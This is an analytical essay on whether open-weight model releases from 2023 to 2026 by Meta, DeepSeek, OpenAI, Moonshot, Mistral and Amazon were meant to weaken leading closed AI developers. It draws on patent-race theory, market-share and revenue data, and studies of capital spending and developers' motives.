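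Catching up can also change whether a government uses a dangerous technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, finds that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Releasing weights that close the gap could therefore lead the laggard to deploy a system it otherwise wouldn't. Greater hostility can reverse this effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk between countries with little enmity but raises it between bitter rivals. A release that narrows the gap might therefore make bitter rivals more careful and less hostile countries less careful.

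Governments also enter races because they misjudge their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued without knowing how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail. Open weights from a foreign developer give a government some evidence of what the developer's country can do, but can't rule out a secret project that is further ahead.

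A government might also join the race in order to make it safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve welfare. Open weights would let a public laboratory start closer to the frontier and spend more of its budget on safety, but they would give the same head start to a government that cared only about winning.

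## Do the releases of 2023 to 2026 look like defensive publication?

The patent models suggest four signs that a developer released weights to weaken a rival:

- The developer trails the rival, so it has less to lose by giving its model away.
- It releases the model when the rival is close to a decisive gain, as the laggard in Bar's model does.
- The model does work that the rival charges for.
- Afterwards, the rival expects less profit or invests less.

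No single sign is strong evidence that a release was defensive. Almost every developer trails someone, and any model good enough to attract users will overlap with a rival's product. Timing could be better evidence, but AI has no equivalent of a patent filing date. Zhang and colleagues counted 48 to 74 comparable or better rival models launched during the life of each leading model they tracked, more than one every two weeks. If such launches came at random, a developer that ignored them when choosing its own release date would still have at least a 63 percent chance of releasing within a week of one.

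### Meta

Meta intended its first Llama model, released in February 2023, only for researchers. The model leaked, and Fortune (2024) reports that developers adopted it because it was free and among the best available. In July, Meta released Llama 2, a would-be challenger to OpenAI's GPT-4, and let most companies use it commercially. According to Fortune (2023), Meta gave safety as its reason, saying that outsiders would find and fix problems quickly and that its own teams could learn from how others used the models.

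Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a more commercial explanation in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Unlike OpenAI, Meta didn't depend on selling access to models. "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research," he wrote (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also complained about the limits Apple had placed on Meta's apps and didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way.

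Meta wanted to be sure that no closed developer would control a technology its products needed. This motive is defensive, but it resembles IBM's "freedom of action" more than a laggard's attempt to spoil a patent, because Meta could achieve its goal even if OpenAI prospered.

Meta's later policy fits less well with an attempt to weaken the leaders. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said the company would be more careful about what it released. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, as a closed product, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares jumped 6 percent.

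In July, an updated Muse Spark still ranked behind the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on a coding test, according to Fortune (2026). If Meta had released the weights of its earlier models mainly to hurt the leaders, it had as much reason to release Muse Spark's.

Meta changed course again in August. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* calls this a direct shot at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Zuckerberg also wanted American open models to beat Chinese ones and asked Washington to remove obstacles to the American models. Nolan suggests that Meta may also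 have wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short.

The larger model followed on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, built for coding and agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks that a model carries out by itself. These uses overlap directly with what the leaders sell. On OpenRouter, the marketplace Zhang and colleagues studied, programming accounts for about half of the traffic classified by use.

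By then, however, Meta had launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A developer that releases a model only after building a better one gives up relatively little, because models lose their earning power within months. Such a release also harms rivals less than releasing the newer model would. Some rivals can even profit from it, because customers can get the weights through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

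### DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek's R1 was the kind of product a laggard would release if it wanted to damage OpenAI. It came out on January 20, 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. R1 performed about as well as o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek charged roughly a tenth of the leading developers' prices or less. The accompanying report also made the training method hard for anyone else to patent.

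The timing of R1's release is weaker evidence of defensive publication. OpenAI was already selling o1 and had shown results from its successor, o3, in December. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November and promised to release it openly, so the launch date probably depended on when the model was ready.

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that keeping a model closed gave even OpenAI only temporary protection. He described openness as more a matter of culture than of business, and as a way to attract talented people. If closed models are soon matched anyway, DeepSeek lost little by giving R1 away, but the release also took little from OpenAI that it wouldn't soon have lost to someone else.

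OpenAI's release doesn't fit the pattern of a trailing firm. Eleven days after R1 came out, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. It said the larger one came close to o4-mini, a model it was selling, on core reasoning tests. Two days later, it launched GPT-5, which surpassed both open models.

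OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a complement to its paid models and as an American foundation for developers to build on. If the release was aimed at anyone, it was probably other developers of open models, especially the Chinese ones whose models were spreading. A leader can take users from such rivals while giving up little, but these rivals didn't pull back. Within a year, Moonshot and Alibaba each unveiled models of more than two trillion parameters, about twenty times the size of the larger gpt-oss model.

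### Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon

Moonshot released its open model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. According to the investor Tunguz, the American developer Thinking Machines had released an open model the day before, Alibaba previewed one three days later, and DeepSeek was finishing its V4. These releases look more like a contest to have the best open model, such as the one between Alice and Bob in the LessWrong discussion, than an attempt to spoil a closed developer's launch.

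Moonshot also had a commercial reason to want others to use its models, as its partnership with Cursor over Kimi K2.5 had shown. Most customers would have to rent K3 from a hosting company, so Moonshot could earn money from similar arrangements.

The French developer Mistral came closest to saying that it wanted to weaken the leaders' position. In September 2023, it said that releasing models openly could help create a credible alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. In late October 2026, it released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). But Mistral also sells AI systems to businesses, so it had a commercial reason to want to be that alternative.

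Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026, and pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI, in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. That works out to about 13 percent of Claude's cost per task passed.

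Prices that low could take business from Anthropic, but Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Damaging Anthropic would reduce the value of that investment. A simpler reason for Amazon to release a cheap model is that many of the companies that use it will rent Amazon's computers to run it.

| Release | Did the developer trail? | Was a rival close to a decisive gain? | Did it cover what rivals sold? |
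|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Yes | No, GPT-4 was already four months old | Partly, as a weaker chatbot model |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes, by a few months | Possibly, since o3 was on its way | Yes, reasoning models |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | No | Only OpenAI itself, with GPT-5 | Yes, along with OpenAI's own cheaper models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes | No clear case, but rival open models arrived the same week | Yes, for customers with access to enough chips |
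| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Yes | No clear case | Yes, coding and agents |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Yes | No clear case | Probably, for business customers |
| Ergo, December 2026 | Yes | No clear case | Yes, cheaper coding work |

### Did the leaders' head start shrink?

A shorter head start would lower the leaders' expected profits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. It also found that the current gap in scores is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

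If free models had made the leaders slow down, and open developers had kept up their pace, the lag should have shrunk. It has widened slightly instead. This is only weak evidence that the leaders didn't slow down, because the open developers may have slowed down too.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure doesn't show which capabilities open models have matched.

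Zhang and colleagues found that the gap in measured capability roughly halved between early 2024 and May 2026, but they started from an earlier date and used a different scale. Both findings could be right if most of the narrowing happened before late 2025.

### How quickly does a model lose its revenue?

Closed developers rarely change their list prices, but Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 percent a year, almost entirely because new models were cheaper or better.

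Open models aren't always much cheaper, either. In July 2026, Tunguz calculated that the median open model near the frontier cost about 15 percent less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90 percent less.

Zhang and colleagues measured how competition affects a model's revenue by reconstructing weekly sales on OpenRouter from archived copies of its pages. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed by its list price and calculated its share of all paid revenue. They then followed 62 models that ranked in the top tenth for capability at launch. Starting from its fourth week on sale, the typical model lost half its share within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year.

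To find out where the lost share went, they assumed that models at least six months old with unchanged prices had stopped gaining or losing appeal in their own right. They then used any further decline in those models' share to measure how much the competition had improved. By this estimate, newer models from other developers took about 84 percent of the share that a leading model lost in its first year. The developer's own newer models took 14 percent, or about a third if customers prefer to stay with the same developer. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

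This shows how quickly rival launches erode a model's revenue, but the 84 percent includes closed rivals as well as open ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate the open-weight effect separately, by asking what would happen if every closed developer stopped improving and the free alternative kept pace with the former frontier:

yearly loss of share = θ × s × g

Here θ, which they estimate at 2.74, measures how strongly customers respond to capability, s is the free alternative's market share, and g, about 1.03, is how fast the frontier advances each year. With s at 19 percent, the loss is about 0.53 on a logarithmic scale, so a closed developer would lose 41 percent of its share in a year. Halving the gap between open and closed models raises s to 39 percent and the loss to 1.09, so the developer would lose 66 percent of its share.

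That is a large effect, but it was calculated from the model, not measured from any actual release. The free alternative in their data also includes free versions of closed models and models they couldn't identify, while paid use of models such as DeepSeek's is counted among the rivals.

A model's revenue can nearly hold steady while its share falls. Among the leading models still on sale after a year, the typical one had lost 91 percent of its share, but it earned only 8 percent less than before because revenue on OpenRouter had grown about twelvefold. But OpenRouter grew unusually fast. If its revenue had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the typical model would have earned 67 to 78 percent less than before.

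Developers hold their positions much longer than individual models do. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a launch puts a developer ahead, its lead in capability shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent a year, but they found no measurable decline in the extra revenue over that period. A free model can therefore make a closed model obsolete without doing much lasting damage to the closed model's developer, provided that developer keeps launching better models.

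### What happened after DeepSeek-R1?

R1 should have been a good test of whether an open release forces a leader to cut its prices. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices barely moved in the eight weeks after its launch, even for models that cost far more than DeepSeek's. Large customers may have negotiated discounts that list prices don't show.

The leading closed model on OpenRouter kept its customers too. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 83 percent of paid revenue there in February 2025, the month after R1 came out. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's launch, though other developers launched comparable models in the same weeks. R1 may still have taken a good deal of work from paid models. It was so cheap that even heavy use added little to its share of revenue, and the data omit people who ran it on their own computers.

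The stock market reacted more strongly. On January 27, 2025, a week after the release, the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. Alphabet fell about 4 percent and Microsoft about 2 percent, while Meta rose nearly 2 percent.

These movements don't isolate the effect of releasing the weights, because investors were also reacting to reports that DeepSeek had trained its models very cheaply and to the sudden popularity of its chatbot app. Nvidia sells chips, so its fall suggests that investors feared lower spending on computing as well as lower profits for closed developers. That fear didn't last, and by July Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the fall.

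OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price at the time, but OpenAI's fundraising gives some indication of investors' expectations. At the end of March 2025, it announced a funding round at a $300 billion valuation, almost double the $157 billion of the previous October. Investors apparently didn't think R1 had ruined OpenAI's prospects, though they might have paid even more without it.

### Why doesn't rising spending settle the question?

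The leaders' revenue has grown a lot since then. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $10 billion in mid-2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that specialist forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July.

Capital spending has also risen. Less than three weeks after R1's release, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $325 billion in 2025, according to a press compilation that Zhang and colleagues cite. They actually spent about $410 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives their plans for 2026:

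| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |

At the top of these ranges, the total would be about $740 billion, or 80 percent more than in 2025.

The steep rise in spending doesn't show that free models did nothing to discourage investment. To measure their effect, we would need to know how much these companies would have spent without them. If they would have spent $450 billion in 2025, the releases reduced spending by $40 billion, to $410 billion. If they would have spent $380 billion, the releases increased it by $30 billion.

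An increase in capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta is quite possible, because someone has to buy the chips that run open models. The first three can rent computing power to customers whether they use open or closed models. The four companies' capital spending also isn't the same as the leading developers' spending on their next models, since Meta is itself one of the main companies releasing weights.

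The revenue figures have the same problem. The forecasters Todd reviewed already knew that free models existed, so the leaders' better-than-expected results are evidence against a collapse in their income. But AI capabilities also improved faster than most people expected, so revenue might have been even higher without free competitors.

A fall in revenue wouldn't have settled the question either, because a free model can reduce a developer's revenue without changing its incentive to build the next model. A better test would compare similar closed developers, or uses of AI, before and after a release that affected some much more than others. Zhang and colleagues' data on individual uses could support part of such a test. A leading model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, while its share of translation work doesn't measurably decline in the first year. If developers invested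 less in the uses where a free model had just become strong, a comparison between uses could show this even while total spending was rising.

### What do the releasing companies gain?

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) try to infer developers' motives from what they chose to release. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, based on its weights, licence, data and architecture, and on how freely others could adapt and run it. They also counted how many developers built on each model each month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

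They assume that a company keeps making its model more open until a little more openness would cost as much as it brings in:

marginal cost = φ × short-run gain + ν × long-run gain

The short-run gain comes from more developers using the company's current model, and some of them may buy related services. The long-run gain comes from what the company learns from those developers, which it can use to improve its next model. Jamison and Yu estimate φ and ν, the values companies place on these two gains.

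Openness makes developers more likely to adopt weaker models but can make them less likely to adopt stronger ones. Replacing a restrictive custom licence with a standard open-source one raises a model's openness score by one twelfth. This would raise the odds that a developer adopts the model by about 39 percent at the median quality in the sample, but lower them by about 16 percent at the highest quality. Jamison and Yu suggest that developers gain less from having the weights of stronger models because these models are often too large for them to run themselves.

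They also find that 100 more developers building on a model are associated with a 0.05 rise in the next model's quality score. This is a substantial improvement, since the best model in the sample scored 0.575, but the estimate comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak.

Jamison and Yu conclude that short-run gains cover less than half of the immediate cost of openness. Their estimate of φ is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.016, while the value placed on long-run gains is clearly positive. Only Qwen shows a clear short-run benefit, and the estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral can't be distinguished from zero.

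Developers also tended to make their models less open as they approached the frontier, which fits the prediction that a laggard has more reason to release than a leader. But this trend could exist because strong models are easier to sell, not because laggards want to hurt their rivals.

The study can't rule out a defensive motive, because its equation leaves out competition with closed models. If Meta opened Llama partly to limit OpenAI's power over prices, the estimates could wrongly count some of that benefit as part of the long-run gain from a better next model.

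The size of the costs is also uncertain. To calculate them, Jamison and Yu had to assume that φ was 2.5, but they then used those costs to estimate φ at 0.03. When they repeated the calculation using each new estimate, the results didn't converge. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that companies don't release weights for immediate income than for any claim about what companies hope to gain later.

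### Other reasons to release a model

Several other motives could explain most of these releases. A company may sell something that becomes more valuable when good models are cheap. Amazon, for example, rents out computing power, and Meta puts AI assistants into its apps and glasses. A company may also want developers to build on its model, to learn from them and sell them other services later. It may want to recruit researchers who like to see others use their work, as Liang suggested. Or it may want government support, which is easier to ask for if open models are part of a national contest. Both Meta and Amazon have presented their models as American competitors to China's.

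These motives lead to different choices. A company that sells hosting or apps would release weights even if no closed developer led the market, and would want them cheap to run. A company that wanted to attract more developers would also release small models that barely compete with the leaders' products, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. One trying to recruit researchers would put more effort into publishing its methods, and one seeking government support would probably time its releases around political decisions.

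A developer trying to hurt a leader would pay most attention to the leader's plans. If OpenAI unexpectedly postponed a major launch, such a developer would have reason to hold back its own model until OpenAI was nearly ready, while a company with any of the other motives would probably go ahead. A developer trying to hurt the leader would also release whichever model most reduced the leader's sales, even if hardly anyone built on it. Meta released the less damaging of its two models when it opened Muse Spark but kept Muse Wonder closed.
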